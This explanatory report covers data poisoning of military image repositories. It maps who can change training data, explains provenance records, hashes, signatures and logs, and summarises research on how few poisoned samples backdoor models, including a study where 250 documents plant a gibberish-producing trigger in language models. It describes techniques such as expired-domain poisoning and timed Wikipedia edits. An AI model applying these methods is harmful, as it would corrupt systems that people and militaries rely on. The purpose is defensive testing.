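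Such a document could still matter if it contained labelling instructions. Suppose someone changes one line so that annotators must label any vessel under 60 metres a "patrol boat". Honest annotators would then mislabel hundreds of small missile boats. The log would correctly name each annotator, and a second annotator following the same instructions would agree with the first. The tester should therefore include everyone who can edit the instructions in the list of writers.

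### Import jobs, cleaning jobs and connected applications

Programs do much of the writing in a large repository. An import job copies in new data, and a cleaning job removes duplicates or damaged files. Each usually runs under a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. Service accounts easily end up with more access than they need. An engineer repeating a failed import may let the job overwrite existing records, and the permission may stay in place for years because removing it could break something.

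A cleaning job can also let other writers exceed their permissions. Suppose the job keeps the newer of two nearly identical pictures. A unit that is only allowed to add pictures can then download an old one, alter it slightly and upload it again. The job deletes the original, and the unit has replaced a picture it had no permission to change.

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control prototype, NGC2, shows how people and applications can gain broad access before controls are ready. According to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), its data layer is meant to be a common source for battlefield applications. On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, wrote in an internal memo about an early version, "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing." BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield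 communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) quotes the memo. Any authorised user could open all applications and data, regardless of clearance or need, and no log tracked what they did. The platform also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment.

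Pomerleau reports in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that Chiulli also wrote that the Army could not ensure the "security and integrity" of the platform. This is the closest the published passages come to addressing who could alter data. They describe users who could see and misuse information, but do not state that an ordinary user could change someone else's records, and they do not mention training data. The missing log is the most important finding for a table of who can write to the repository, because if someone had changed a record, the Army might have been unable to identify them.

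The contractors and the Army responded quickly. Anduril, which led the work, called the findings an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Collins (2025) reported that the Army had identified and resolved the risks. By August 2026, the prototype combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, and an Army official told reporters that every application first went through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews. *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (Axios, 2026) reports that during recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether an attacker had compromised it.

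These measures probably make it harder to take over an application, although the assurances come from the Army and its suppliers. They would do less to stop someone from submitting false records through a sound application. This will matter more as the system spreads. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Army had chosen Anduril to lead the common data layer under a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion. If the Army later trains models on recordings from that layer, anyone who had write access could have affected the training data.

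### Cloud and platform administrators

Anyone who controls the storage, including administrators who have no reason to edit pictures of ships, can usually replace a file, restore an old version or give another account new permissions. They may do so without opening the labelling tool, so its log would not record the change.

In July 2025, ProPublica revealed that engineers in China could influence Pentagon systems without having accounts on them. Microsoft had used these engineers for nearly a decade to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud. The department required people who handled sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents, so the company used Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts, as intermediaries. An engineer would briefly describe a job, such as updating a firewall, and send the commands, which the escort pasted into the federal system.

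The escort made the entries and was supposed to check the engineer, but many escorts could not judge what they were entering. One contractor advertised escort jobs that paid from $18 an hour and required a secret clearance, but listed some technical skills only as preferred. Its team of about 50 handled hundreds of interactions a month with engineers in China. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system, said escorts would have no idea if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious. He also thought the engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

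ProPublica found that people in China could supply commands for Pentagon systems and that the escorts often could not tell what those commands did. Microsoft said that its global workers had no direct access to customer data or systems, and that an internal process reviewed requests for safety. A former vice president cited audit logs as another safeguard. ProPublica reported no known attack through the arrangement and described no change to training data. The arrangement covered sensitive information below the classified level, including material that directly supports military operations, so the findings do not apply to a labelled image store on a classified network.

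ProPublica later obtained a security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the department and found that it did not mention operations in China or foreign engineers. A tester who copied the list of administrators from such a plan would have missed the engineers. Watching a real maintenance session and asking where each command came from would have been a better test.

Microsoft stopped using the China-based engineers on the department's systems that July. ProPublica reported that Hegseth wrote that engineers from any foreign country should "NEVER" maintain or access the systems. The September rules were less strict, and still allow staff from "non-adversarial countries" to work on the cloud under escort, according to ProPublica, but escorts must be technically qualified in the systems concerned. Companies must also keep logs that identify the escort and the person escorted, and record that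 person's country, the commands and any settings changed. A tester should still list both people, and can now ask for a log that connects them.

Companies that train models on the department's behalf may gain similar influence. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan, reported in March 2026, to train copies of commercial models on classified data in accredited data centres. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff with clearances could access it only in rare cases. Any of those staff who prepared the copy of the data used for training could change what the model learns, even with read-only access to the repository.

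### Commercial, open-source and allied feeds

Outside suppliers can sometimes change a dataset after its users have decided to trust it. The classic demonstration is *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), which studied ten public image datasets. Most were too large or too legally awkward to distribute as pictures, so their maintainers published lists of web addresses with captions or other labels, and each user downloaded the pictures.

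Some of the websites on those lists had since closed, and anyone could buy their expired domain names. The new owner could then put a different picture at the old address, and everyone who downloaded the dataset afterwards would receive it. At 2023 prices, $60 bought control of at least 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its about 400 million pictures. For $1,000, a buyer could control at least 0.61 percent of FaceScrub, a small, older set of celebrity faces.

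The buyer could change pictures but not captions. To test whether this was enough, Carlini and colleagues chose captions that suited their purpose, replaced 1,000 of the matching pictures (0.00025 percent of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M, and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen image as intended 60 percent of the time. In a variant of the attack, a safety filter flagged a chosen image as unsuitable in more than 90 percent of attempts.

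To check whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains per dataset and returned an error message instead of a picture. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that anyone had already carried out the attack and found none. In one dataset, a single domain had a new owner and different images, but the owner was only showing advertisements.

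Their other attack used Wikipedia, where anyone can edit an article but volunteers soon undo most vandalism. Many language models learn from copies of the whole encyclopedia. A program copies the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month, taking the articles in numerical order. Carlini and colleagues could predict to within about 30 minutes when it would reach a given article. An attacker could make a false edit shortly before then, and it would stay in the copy even if a volunteer removed it from the live page minutes later. The researchers estimated that 6.5 percent of such edits would get into the English copy. For other languages, the median estimate was 8.2 percent and the highest was 25.3 percent. They made no edits, and they expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below these rates.

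A closed defense repository could have the same weakness if it takes snapshots on a fixed schedule. An annotator could change some labels the evening before a snapshot and correct them the next morning. The live data would then look correct, but every model trained on that snapshot would learn the false labels. A repository can prevent this by holding each snapshot for review and applying any corrections made in the meantime before releasing it. Carlini and colleagues recommended the same for Wikipedia, where they estimated that lengthening this review period from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 percent.

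Some dataset keepers have since responded, and six of the ten datasets now come with cryptographic hashes of the pictures, which the most popular download program can check. However, three large datasets released after the study first appeared had no hashes. Checking hashes also rejects pictures with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Most of the others failed because websites had resized or re-encoded them. A user who needs those other 1.8 million pictures will be tempted to turn the check off. Most of the independent download programs for two older face datasets had never checked the hashes.

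A hash also cannot show whether the original picture was sound. For a defense program, it matters whether anyone used these datasets, or a base model trained on them, and when they downloaded the pictures, because a copy made before the hashes became available may contain something the keepers never saw.

Commercial satellite companies have a more limited version of the same power. If a repository automatically accepts corrected versions of earlier deliveries, a supplier, or someone who has broken into its systems, can replace pictures that annotators have already labelled, and the old labels would stay attached to the new pictures.

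Allied data is harder to list because each ally has its own crews, annotators and administrators. GAO noted that a test of NGC2 in early 2026 had integrated data with multinational partners. An American table may give such a partner a single row, but only the ally can list everyone and everything that row covers.

### Models that write labels

Labelling by hand is slow, so developers often have a model suggest labels for people to confirm. Scale AI's *Scale is the AI partner for the US Public Sector* advertises machine learning to speed up annotation but does not describe how much the company's staff review. NGA has not said whether any detections from Maven's models later became training labels.

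A model counts as a writer if the repository stores its answers as labels. Reviewers have to identify a ship themselves when the picture is unlabelled, but if they see the model's suggestion of "patrol boat", they only have to press a key to agree. People working quickly tend to accept plausible suggestions, so two reviewers who see the same one may make the same mistake.

Some systems may skip review when the model's confidence is high. A successfully poisoned model can assign equally high confidence to the answers its attacker trained it to give, so its confidence is not an independent check.

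A model that labels new data can also spread earlier poisoning. Suppose someone relabels 50 pictures of a missile boat as "patrol boat", and a model trained on them learns the error. If the repository uses that model to label 400 new pictures of the same boat, it may add 400 more false labels. Removing the original 50 later would leave the new ones in place, correctly logged as the output of a trusted model. The table should therefore list the exact version of the model, the data snapshot it was trained on and everyone who could replace the model.

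### Staging what the sensors record

An adversary may also influence a repository by choosing what the sensors that supply it see, which requires no access to a computer. A navy that knows a patrol aircraft's usual route, or when a satellite will pass overhead, can arrange a scene in time for the picture. Like the attack on Wikipedia, this method relies on a predictable schedule.

Decoys are the simplest form. If a navy disguises a barge as a frigate and an annotator labels it "frigate", the repository gains a genuine picture with a false label. Models trained on many such pictures may learn to treat the decoy's features as a frigate's.

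Staging could also create a backdoor from correct labels. Suppose a navy paints the same symbol on dozens of its fishing boats and sails them past the patrol aircraft for a year. Annotators correctly label them "fishing boat", and a model may learn to associate the symbol with that label. In wartime, the navy paints the symbol on its frigates to try to make the model label them as fishing boats too. This requires no break-in, and a review of every label would find no mistake.

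This would be hard to do well. The symbol adds little if a model already recognises a fishing boat by its shape. The navy could make the shape harder to see, perhaps with tarpaulins, but then the annotator might not know how to label the boat either. The boat could solve that problem by truthfully identifying itself by radio. The navy also cannot see which pictures someone kept for training or test whether the backdoor works, and it has to pay for boats and crews. It might still find the attempt worthwhile, because the boats can go on fishing and an observer would have trouble proving hostile intent.

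### A table for the invented repository

Suppose the tester applies this method to the invented repository. Of its 1,000,000 labels, about 200,000 came with the bulk transfer from the older store. Labelling teams produced the rest, with 25 annotators setting 500,000 by hand (20,000 each) and a labelling model setting the other 300,000. The entries below are also invented.

| Invented writer and route | Nominal permission | Effective power | Check in the way | Log that remains |
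|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol squadron, through an upload page | Add its own recordings | Replace any picture by uploading a near-duplicate | File format only | Name of a shared account |
| Annotator, through the labelling tool | Label assigned pictures | Falsify up to 20,000 labels | A colleague relabels one picture in ten | Name, time, old and new label |
| Import account, through a nightly script | Add new pictures and labels | Overwrite all 1,000,000 labels | None | "Job completed" |
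| Cleaning job, through a weekly script | Delete duplicates and damaged files | Delete up to 10,000 pictures a week | Weekly limit | Number of deletions |
| Cloud administrator, through the storage system | Maintain storage | Change or delete anything, including logs | None | A log that the administrator can erase |
| Satellite company, through a data feed | Deliver new pictures | Replace any picture it has supplied | Order number | Delivery receipt |
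| Labelling model, through the labelling tool | Suggest labels | Set 300,000 labels without review | The model's own confidence score | Model name, without version |
| Foreign navy, through the scenes it stages | None | Influence pictures taken along known routes | Annotators' judgement | Time and place of each picture |

The import account has the largest gap between the two columns. It exists to add data, but after the bulk transfer nobody removed its permission to overwrite labels. Three engineers know its password. Nine others can edit the nightly script, which runs without review, so at least twelve people can change any label in the repository. Investigators would learn from the log only that the job had finished.

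The managers can fix most of this by letting the account add records but not overwrite them. The twelve engineers could still attach false labels to new pictures, but they could not change the existing million. Corrections would need a separate route, perhaps with approval from a second person.

The annotators seem less dangerous, though they could still do harm with labels for rare ships. If one of them falsifies ten labels, the chance that no colleague relabels any of those pictures is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If a colleague finds a false label, it will probably look like an ordinary mistake. The managers could ask for a second opinion on every picture of the rarest ships, which would take little work because there are so few of these pictures.

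The administrator has to keep write access to maintain the storage, but the managers can send a copy of the log to a system that the administrator does not control. This makes a change harder to hide, although it does not prevent one.

The foreign navy has no permission that the managers could revoke, but they can limit how many pictures from one route or season go into a snapshot, and have annotators compare suspicious scenes with other sensors' recordings. Both measures have a drawback, because the busiest routes may also provide the only good pictures of the most important ships.

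## Checking where the data came from

A tester needs provenance to learn who changed the repository's data, because a table of writers shows only who could have changed it. Provenance is the record of where a data item came from, who handled it and what they did to it.

### The record to ask for

The record for each picture should begin with the sensor, followed by the times when the picture was recorded and when it reached the repository. It should name every person and program that handled the picture and describe what each did. Even routine cropping or resizing produces a different file, so the repository should keep the original and note which version of which script made the new one. A separate label history should list every label the picture has carried, who set it and which instructions they followed. The record should also list the snapshots that contain the picture and the training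 runs that used those snapshots.

A complete record for one picture in the invented repository might look like this.

| Part of the record | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Patrol aircraft 12, nose camera, flight 88 |
| Time | Recorded May 3 at 09:14, uploaded May 4 at 17:40 |
| Handlers | Upload laptop 3, import account, annotators 17 and 4 |
| Transformations | Cropped by script version 2.3, original kept |
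| Label history | "Patrol boat" (annotator 17, May 9), then "missile boat" (annotator 4, June 20) |
| Use | Snapshot 7 (June 1) and snapshot 8 (July 1), one training run by program C on each |

The picture spent more than a day outside the repository, where someone could have altered it before the managers had a copy. Its label also changed between the two snapshots, so the ship was labeled a patrol boat in the training data for program C's first model and a missile boat in the data for its second. If the repository kept only the current label, nobody could see that the label had changed.

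The tester should ask for a list of every picture and label in the snapshot, the rule for choosing them, the names of the people who ran and approved the selection, and a list of what they left out. The log of each training run should list the snapshot used, any base model, the version of the training code, and the hash of the resulting model file.

An attacker may also target these records. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies published guidance on securing AI data. NSA (2025) warns that malicious changes to metadata, the descriptive information attached to data, put the AI system at risk. It advises developers to check that the metadata is complete and consistent before training. A tester should also ask whether a machine wrote each entry at the time or a person filled it in later.

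### Hashes and signatures

The simplest protection is a cryptographic hash, like the one the tester used to match a weapon's model file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The repository's managers compute the hash when a picture arrives, and a program computes it again before training. If the two match, the file has not changed since it arrived.

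The comparison can detect only changes made between the two computations. If a crew member altered the picture on the laptop before the managers hashed it, the altered file will pass every later check. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance that it revised with seven allied agencies in March 2026, also warns that hashes and signatures can confirm only that data matches what its source published, so they cannot reveal changes made before publication.

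Managers can also make the check worthless by storing the hashes beside the pictures, where an administrator can replace both. If they hash the picture but not its label, someone using the invented repository's import account could overwrite every label, and all 1,000,000 pictures would still pass. Hashing the whole record, including the label, time and place, is safer.

A digital signature connects the record to a person or device. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. To sign a record, the signer's computer hashes it and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the record, but only someone with the private key can produce it. A certificate authority issues certificates that identify each public key's owner. An administrator who replaces a label can compute a new hash but cannot produce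 the annotator's signature.

The NSA recommends that the original data be signed and that each revision be signed by the person who made it. It also recommends signature methods that should withstand a future quantum computer, which is sensible for military images that may stay in use for decades.

A signature made at upload protects a false label just as well as a true one. If a bribed annotator labels a missile boat "fishing boat" and signs the record, the signature shows that the annotator chose the label and that nobody has changed it since. This helps an investigator who already suspects the label, but it doesn't protect a program that trains on it. Shared keys weaken even this evidence, as the squadron's shared upload account does. If an escort pastes in an engineer's commands, the changes would carry the escort's signature.

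Signing earlier helps because a camera with its own key could sign each picture as it recorded it, and any alteration on the laptop would then break the signature. However, the camera would also sign a picture of a barge disguised as a frigate, and the signature would not reveal the disguise. The NSA acknowledges a similar limit in content credentials, which attach signed details of origin and editing to a media file. They help people judge whether a picture is authentic, but do not by themselves show whether its content is true.

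### Logs that expose rewriting

An append-only log accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. If an annotator corrects a label, the correction becomes a new entry and the old label stays readable. To expose any rewriting, the log's software computes a running hash. If eₙ is the nth entry and H is the hash function, then

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ).

Suppose entry 500 in a log of 10,000 entries shows annotator 17 changing a label, and an administrator later replaces "annotator 17" with "annotator 4". This changes h₅₀₀, which changes h₅₀₁, and so on up to h₁₀₀₀₀. Anyone who kept the old value of h₁₀₀₀₀ can tell that someone has rewritten the log.

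The administrator can recompute all 9,501 affected hashes in a moment, so the log will look consistent to anyone who did not keep the old value. The managers therefore need to send the latest hash, which is only 32 bytes, to an office that the administrator does not control, perhaps every night. NSA recommends a signed, append-only ledger of data changes so that no single party can manipulate the data undetected. An administrator who controls the ledger, the signing key and every copy of the latest hash could still do so.

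NSA also advises storing a picture as a new entry after each lasting change, such as a crop or a flip, and describing the change. It accepts that managers may need to delete old material, such as a picture that someone put on the wrong network by mistake. The log can still keep the picture's hash, the date and the name of whoever ordered the deletion.

A log contains only what its designers chose to record. Making it tamper-proof would not make the import account's "job completed" entry more informative, or add entries for recordings that a squadron chose not to upload.

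### Proving that one file belongs to a snapshot

A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, reduces a snapshot to a single hash. For a snapshot of four pictures with hashes a, b, c and d, the managers hash a and b together, hash c and d together, and then hash the two results together. The final hash is called the root, and a change to any picture changes it.

To prove that the third of four pictures belongs to the snapshot, the managers supply two hashes, d and the combined hash of a and b. The tester hashes the picture to get c, combines c with d, combines the result with the hash of a and b, and compares the outcome with the root.

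Each doubling of the number of files adds one hash to the proof. The invented repository's 1,000,000 files form 500,000 pairs, then 250,000, and so on until only the root is left after 20 rounds, because 1,000,000 lies between 2¹⁹ (524,288) and 2²⁰ (1,048,576). A proof for one file therefore needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A list of all the file hashes would take 32 megabytes.

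These short proofs are useful for spot checks. A tester who finds a picture on a contractor's server can check it against the root without seeing any other picture, which helps if the tester isn't cleared to see the rest. The full list is better for bulk checks, because separate proofs for program C's 250,000 pictures would take up 160 megabytes, five times as much as the list.

The tree also makes it quick to compare two snapshots. If the roots differ, the tester compares each half of one tree with the same half of the other, follows the half that differs and repeats the step. Finding one changed file among a million takes about 20 rounds instead of a check of every file.

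A valid proof shows that a file was in the snapshot, but the file may still be poisoned. An ordinary tree also gives no short proof that a particular poisoned picture is absent. If the managers sort the hashes, they can prove this by showing the tester two neighbouring entries that the picture's hash would fall between. A dishonest administrator could also give different roots to different programs, so programs A to E should compare the roots they receive.

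NSA advises developers to verify the database's certificate every time they open the database for a training run. If the check fails, they should abort the training and audit the whole database for changes.

### From the snapshot to the model

The root also makes a good name for a snapshot, because any change to the contents changes the root. Keeping many versions can take little extra space, since the repository can store unchanged pictures once. After 2,000 corrections scattered through the hypothetical repository, a new snapshot adds no pictures, only 2,000 label records and roughly 20,000 hashes (about 640 kilobytes), because each correction changes every hash between that record and the root.

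A lineage graph connects these versions to everything made from them. Its points are recordings, labels, scripts, snapshots and models, and an arrow leads from each item to anything made using it. Suppose the invented repository's labelling model was trained on snapshot 5 and then labelled pictures that went into snapshot 8. A tester who found a false label in snapshot 8 could follow the arrows back to the labelling model and the pictures that trained it. Investigators could also follow the arrows forward from a poisoned record to the affected models. Both searches would currently fail in the invented repository because the log records the labelling model's name but not its version.

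According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, lineage tracking that covers every change since a dataset's creation is still "in development". Even a finished system would show only the steps that software or people recorded. An engineer who copies pictures into a private folder and trains a model there may leave no record of doing so.

It is particularly hard to prove that a model was trained on a given snapshot. Hashes can identify the snapshot that the managers released and the model file on the weapon, but they cannot show that the developer trained this model on that snapshot and nothing else. For example, the developer could have added 500 other pictures on the day of training.

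A tester could try to check which data a model was trained on by repeating the training. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends reproducible builds, in which developers release a model's components and build instructions so that users can recreate the model and compare hashes. But two training runs on the same data often produce slightly different parameters, because training involves random choices and parallel processors may add numbers in a different order. Unless the developers controlled these details from the start, the hashes will then differ even if everyone was honest. In most cases, a tester will have to rely on a log signed by the training computer, and so trust whoever administers that computer.

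### Dataset documentation and AI bills of materials

A dataset also needs written documentation of why and how people collected the data, which sensors and labelling instructions they used, what is missing and which uses would be unsuitable. These are claims by the dataset's makers, but a tester can check some of them. If the makers state that all pictures of a missile boat came from three patrols in spring, a picture with bare winter trees behind the boat needs an explanation.

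An AI bill of materials is an inventory of an AI system's components, including its models, datasets and software. It extends the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components. The formats are still being worked out. TechInformed's *CISA G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements* reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its G7 partners have set out minimum contents in seven groups, which cover the properties of datasets as well as models. TechInformed also reported that the March 2026 allied guidance refers readers to an existing format, CycloneDX's Machine Learning Bill of Materials. Dretzka and Gottlieb, one of whom founded two data science teams in the Department of Defense, describe broader bills still in development, which would use hashing and catalog each software component's data, inputs and outputs.

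A bill of materials is most useful in the first stage of tracing, when the tester needs to know which datasets exist. It usually lists whole datasets, so it can be accurate and still leave out serious gaps in the record of where the data came from. For example, Program C's bill could correctly list one snapshot of 250,000 images without showing that 50,000 of them have no known origin. An entry without a hash is even less useful, because the tester cannot tell which version of the dataset the developer used.

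Suppliers may readily cooperate with checks on where data came from. The Department of War's *SWFT RFI Combined Summary*, a digest of industry's replies on secure software, reports that companies were overwhelmingly willing to provide software bills of materials but complained that there were no precise, generally accepted guidelines for documenting compliance. Some companies reported on themselves, while others used third parties. These replies concern software, which has had such inventories for years, so bills of materials for datasets will probably vary more.

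Base models are harder to check because the buyer rarely sees the training data. NSA wants model developers to certify that this data included nothing known to be compromised. A vendor that never looked for poisoned data could honestly certify this, so the tester should ask what the vendor checked and how.

### Data older than its records

No new system can supply records that nobody made at the time. The 200,000 pictures that the invented repository received from the closed store have no record of which sensors took them or which teams labelled them. The managers should still hash and sign the pictures now, with a note that their earlier history is unknown. This will expose later changes, but if someone poisoned the pictures ten years ago, the managers will be signing the poisoned versions.

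Investigators can use independent copies to recover part of the data's history. A satellite company may still have its original deliveries, and a contractor may have a backup from before the transfer. If a stored picture matches a backup from 2019, nobody has changed it since then, provided that the backup was out of the attacker's reach. A match with the satellite company's original covers the longer period since delivery. Neither match can verify a label that someone added afterwards.

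Suppose 120,000 of the pictures match a supplier's originals, 50,000 match an old backup, and 30,000 match nothing. The managers can record these as separate groups, and a program office can decide which groups are good enough for a weapon. Discarding the last 30,000 could remove most of the pictures of a rare ship.

Annotators can also relabel the old pictures without seeing the original labels. At 30 seconds a picture, 200,000 pictures would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. A weapon program could afford this, and it would correct many false labels. It would not remove poison from pictures that have tiny alterations but correct labels, as in the frog attack.

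The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to hold outside data on isolated systems and test it before moving it into their own repositories. Old data without records deserves the same treatment, even if it came from another military office.

### What the official documents require

Four recent documents bear on these records, and most of what they contain is advice.

| Document | Force | Main request about data |
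|---|---|---|
| Guidance by NSA and partners, May 2025 | Advice | Keep a signed, append-only database, with hashes and signed revisions |
| Pentagon tailoring guide, July 2025 | Guidance, with references to binding rules | Document the data's origins and reliability, and select suitable controls |
| Allied guidance on AI supply chains, March 2026 | Advice | Require an AI bill of materials, and quarantine outside data |
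| Pentagon software instruction, September 2026 | Binding, with exceptions | Keep a record of "significant datasets" |

NSA addresses its advice to owners of national security systems and to defense contractors, among others. The advice is therefore meant for military program offices as well as civilians, though program offices can choose not to follow it.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) comes closer to imposing a duty. The department calls its contents "tailoring guidance and best practices" and lets each office select what is appropriate and feasible. But the guide also restates a binding rule that every system needs a valid authorisation before it operates, and it recommends adding a model's source and training background to the evidence for that decision. A tester can therefore ask the authorising official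 for that evidence and reasonably object if the training history is missing, even though the guide does not require one.

The guide's list of suggested security controls covers most of the mechanisms described here. SR-4 is for provenance, SI-7 for integrity checks, AU-9(3) for cryptographic protection of logs and AU-10 for evidence that stops people from denying what they did. The department assigns the provenance control to AI models but not to the infrastructure underneath them, so five programs that share a repository might each document their own training data while nobody documents the repository itself. The guide also does not apply to systems already in operation, although the department wants offices to use it for upgrades where feasible and in annual reviews.

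The Australian Cyber Security Centre states that joint reporting has confirmed that adversaries are already poisoning AI training data, but it names no case. It may be referring to NSA's guidance of May 2025, in which NSA calls the poisoning of large web datasets a viable threat but describes no incident. The claim therefore adds little to the public evidence that poisoning happens, and it does not concern military repositories in particular.

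The one binding requirement comes from the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on September 8. Software projects must keep a record of "models, versions, and significant datasets used to generate or test software" and include it in their evidence packages. The glossary does not define "significant", so a program could argue that 500 pictures from a subcontractor were too few to list, though they might be the only poisoned ones.

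The requirement's scope is also unclear. It appears among rules on using AI to write code, so a program might apply it only to the datasets behind its coding tools. But the department says the purpose is to trace "AI-driven components", which supports a broader reading that includes a target recognizer's training data. Testers should use the broader reading when they ask for the record and see whether anyone objects.

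The instruction is much stricter about software than about data. Software must have a "cryptographically verifiable chain of custody", but for datasets the department requires only the record and doesn't mention hashes, label histories or individual items. The instruction also exempts research and prototype software until it moves into acquisition or operational use. By then, the people who chose a prototype's training pictures may have left. Offices can request exceptions, and the Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive the instruction, since it is not a statute.

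A program office that wants the full record will have to make it a contract requirement. The office could require the contractor to deliver a hash for every training record, the complete label history and a signed log of each training run, and to keep the originals for as long as the weapon is in service.

### How far repositories comply

Air Combat Command, which trains and equips much of the Air Force's combat force, wrote in *Data and Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance* (2026) that a historical lack of cohesive policies had led to ad hoc data management and inconsistent data quality. The instruction, which is mandatory within the command, now requires AI to have auditable data sources. It does not apply to trials of vendors' products, so a model without auditable sources could impress the people testing it before anyone asks about its training data.

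The command was describing its data in general, not labelled images. Evidence from other programs is similarly indirect. An early version of the Army's NGC2 kept no log of what users did, and the operator of the Space Force's data marketplace could not easily supply its older purchase records. Many training repositories may well have similar gaps, but these cases cannot show how many. A tester could request the metrics that the command plans to collect on whether its units follow the data standards.

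A tester can measure a repository's compliance by picking 300 pictures at random and asking the managers to trace each one to its sensor. If they succeed every time, the tester can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the pictures lack a traceable source.

The same sample is a poor way to find an attack. If someone forged the records of 50 pictures out of 1,000,000, the sample would have about a 1.5 percent chance of including any of them. Computers can check the hashes and signatures of all 1,000,000 pictures overnight, but a person often has to compare a record with a flight log or a supplier's archive. The tester should start those manual comparisons with the rare ships and the pictures that passed through the weakest points in the table of writers.

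## How much poisoned data is enough

Fifty altered pictures in a repository of a million might spoil a model or have no effect, and a tester has to judge which is more likely before deciding how hard to look for them. The effect may depend on the poison count, the number of poisoned records in a model's training set, or on the poisoning rate, their share of that set.

Whether a large repository is safer than a small one depends on whether poisoning succeeds because of the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data. Suppose a repository of one million pictures contains 300 poisoned ones, and nine million clean pictures are added. The count is still 300, but the rate falls from 0.03 percent to 0.003 percent. An attacker now needs ten times as many poisoned pictures if success depends on the rate, but no more than before if it depends on the count.

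The rate also depends on which set of pictures the tester divides by. Those 300 pictures are 0.3 percent of the repository's original 100,000 ship pictures, but half of the 600 pictures that show a rare missile boat.

Experiments mostly support using the number of poisoned examples to predict whether a backdoor will work in large language models and in models that learn from captioned pictures. For attacks that damage a model's general performance, they support using the poisoned share of the training data. Neither measure yet predicts success well for the object detectors that military programs use.

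### Early attacks and the one percent figure

Early work showed that backdoors could be hidden, but it is a poor guide to how little poison they need. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays someone else to train a model. They tested the attack on a classifier of handwritten digits and then on a more realistic task. The backdoored models performed as well as the best available ones on the customer's test data, but misbehaved on inputs the attacker chose. This attacker runs the training and can use as much poison as he likes, whereas an annotator or a supplier can change only some of the records.

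Clean-label attacks, such as the one with the altered frog pictures, assume a weaker attacker who leaves every label correct. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) reports that earlier backdoors of this type needed about 1 percent of the training data on average. That would be 10,000 pictures in the invented repository. A satellite company could deliver that many, but a patrol squadron would probably struggle to do so unnoticed. If 1 percent were a firm minimum, a tester could ignore most small groups of suspicious records.

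### Captioned pictures

Carlini and Terzis showed that a smaller amount of poisoned data can be enough. They poisoned models like OpenAI's CLIP, which learn from pictures and captions collected from the web. Such a model turns each picture and caption into a list of numbers, and training makes the two lists similar when the caption belongs to the picture. A user can then classify a new picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog".

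The easier attack was meant to make the model misclassify one chosen picture. It succeeded 40 percent of the time with three poisoned records among 3 million, and 20 percent of the time with fifteen among 15 million in a different dataset. Neither the count nor the rate of poisoned records alone explains this difference, since fifteen records did worse than three at the same rate of one per million. The datasets also differed in content, so testers should expect such figures to vary between repositories.

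A backdoor that worked on any picture with the trigger required more poisoned records. It succeeded about half the time with 300 poisoned records among 3 million, or 0.01 percent. None of the poisoned models was significantly less accurate on ordinary pictures.

Carlini and Terzis then kept the number of poisoned records fixed and varied the size of the dataset. Measuring the success rate directly would have taken too much computing time, so they measured how similar the model's representations of unrelated pictures became when the trigger was added, which predicts success. With 300 poisoned records, the effect stayed almost constant from 50,000 pictures to 3 million, although the poisoned share fell from 0.6 percent to 0.01 percent. With 75, it held up to a million pictures and weakened at two and three million. Dataset size therefore mattered little once there was enough poison, but it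 began to matter near the minimum.

The model's size also made a large difference. A model with 1 million parameters never acquired the backdoor, one with 5 million sometimes did, and one with 30 million did so consistently. Small size may offer less protection to a recognizer that runs on a small drone's computer if it is trained on a labelled military corpus. Carlini and Terzis point out that a captioned dataset is harder to attack in one respect, because the attacker can only influence how the model represents a picture and hope that a wrong classification follows. With a labelled corpus, the attacker can use false labels to train the model directly on the wrong answer.

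### The 250 documents

The best-known evidence on how many poisoned samples an attack needs is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The main runs used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

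The poisoned documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase above 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100.

Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the 13-billion-parameter model. This difference, a factor of about 22, had little effect on the outcome.

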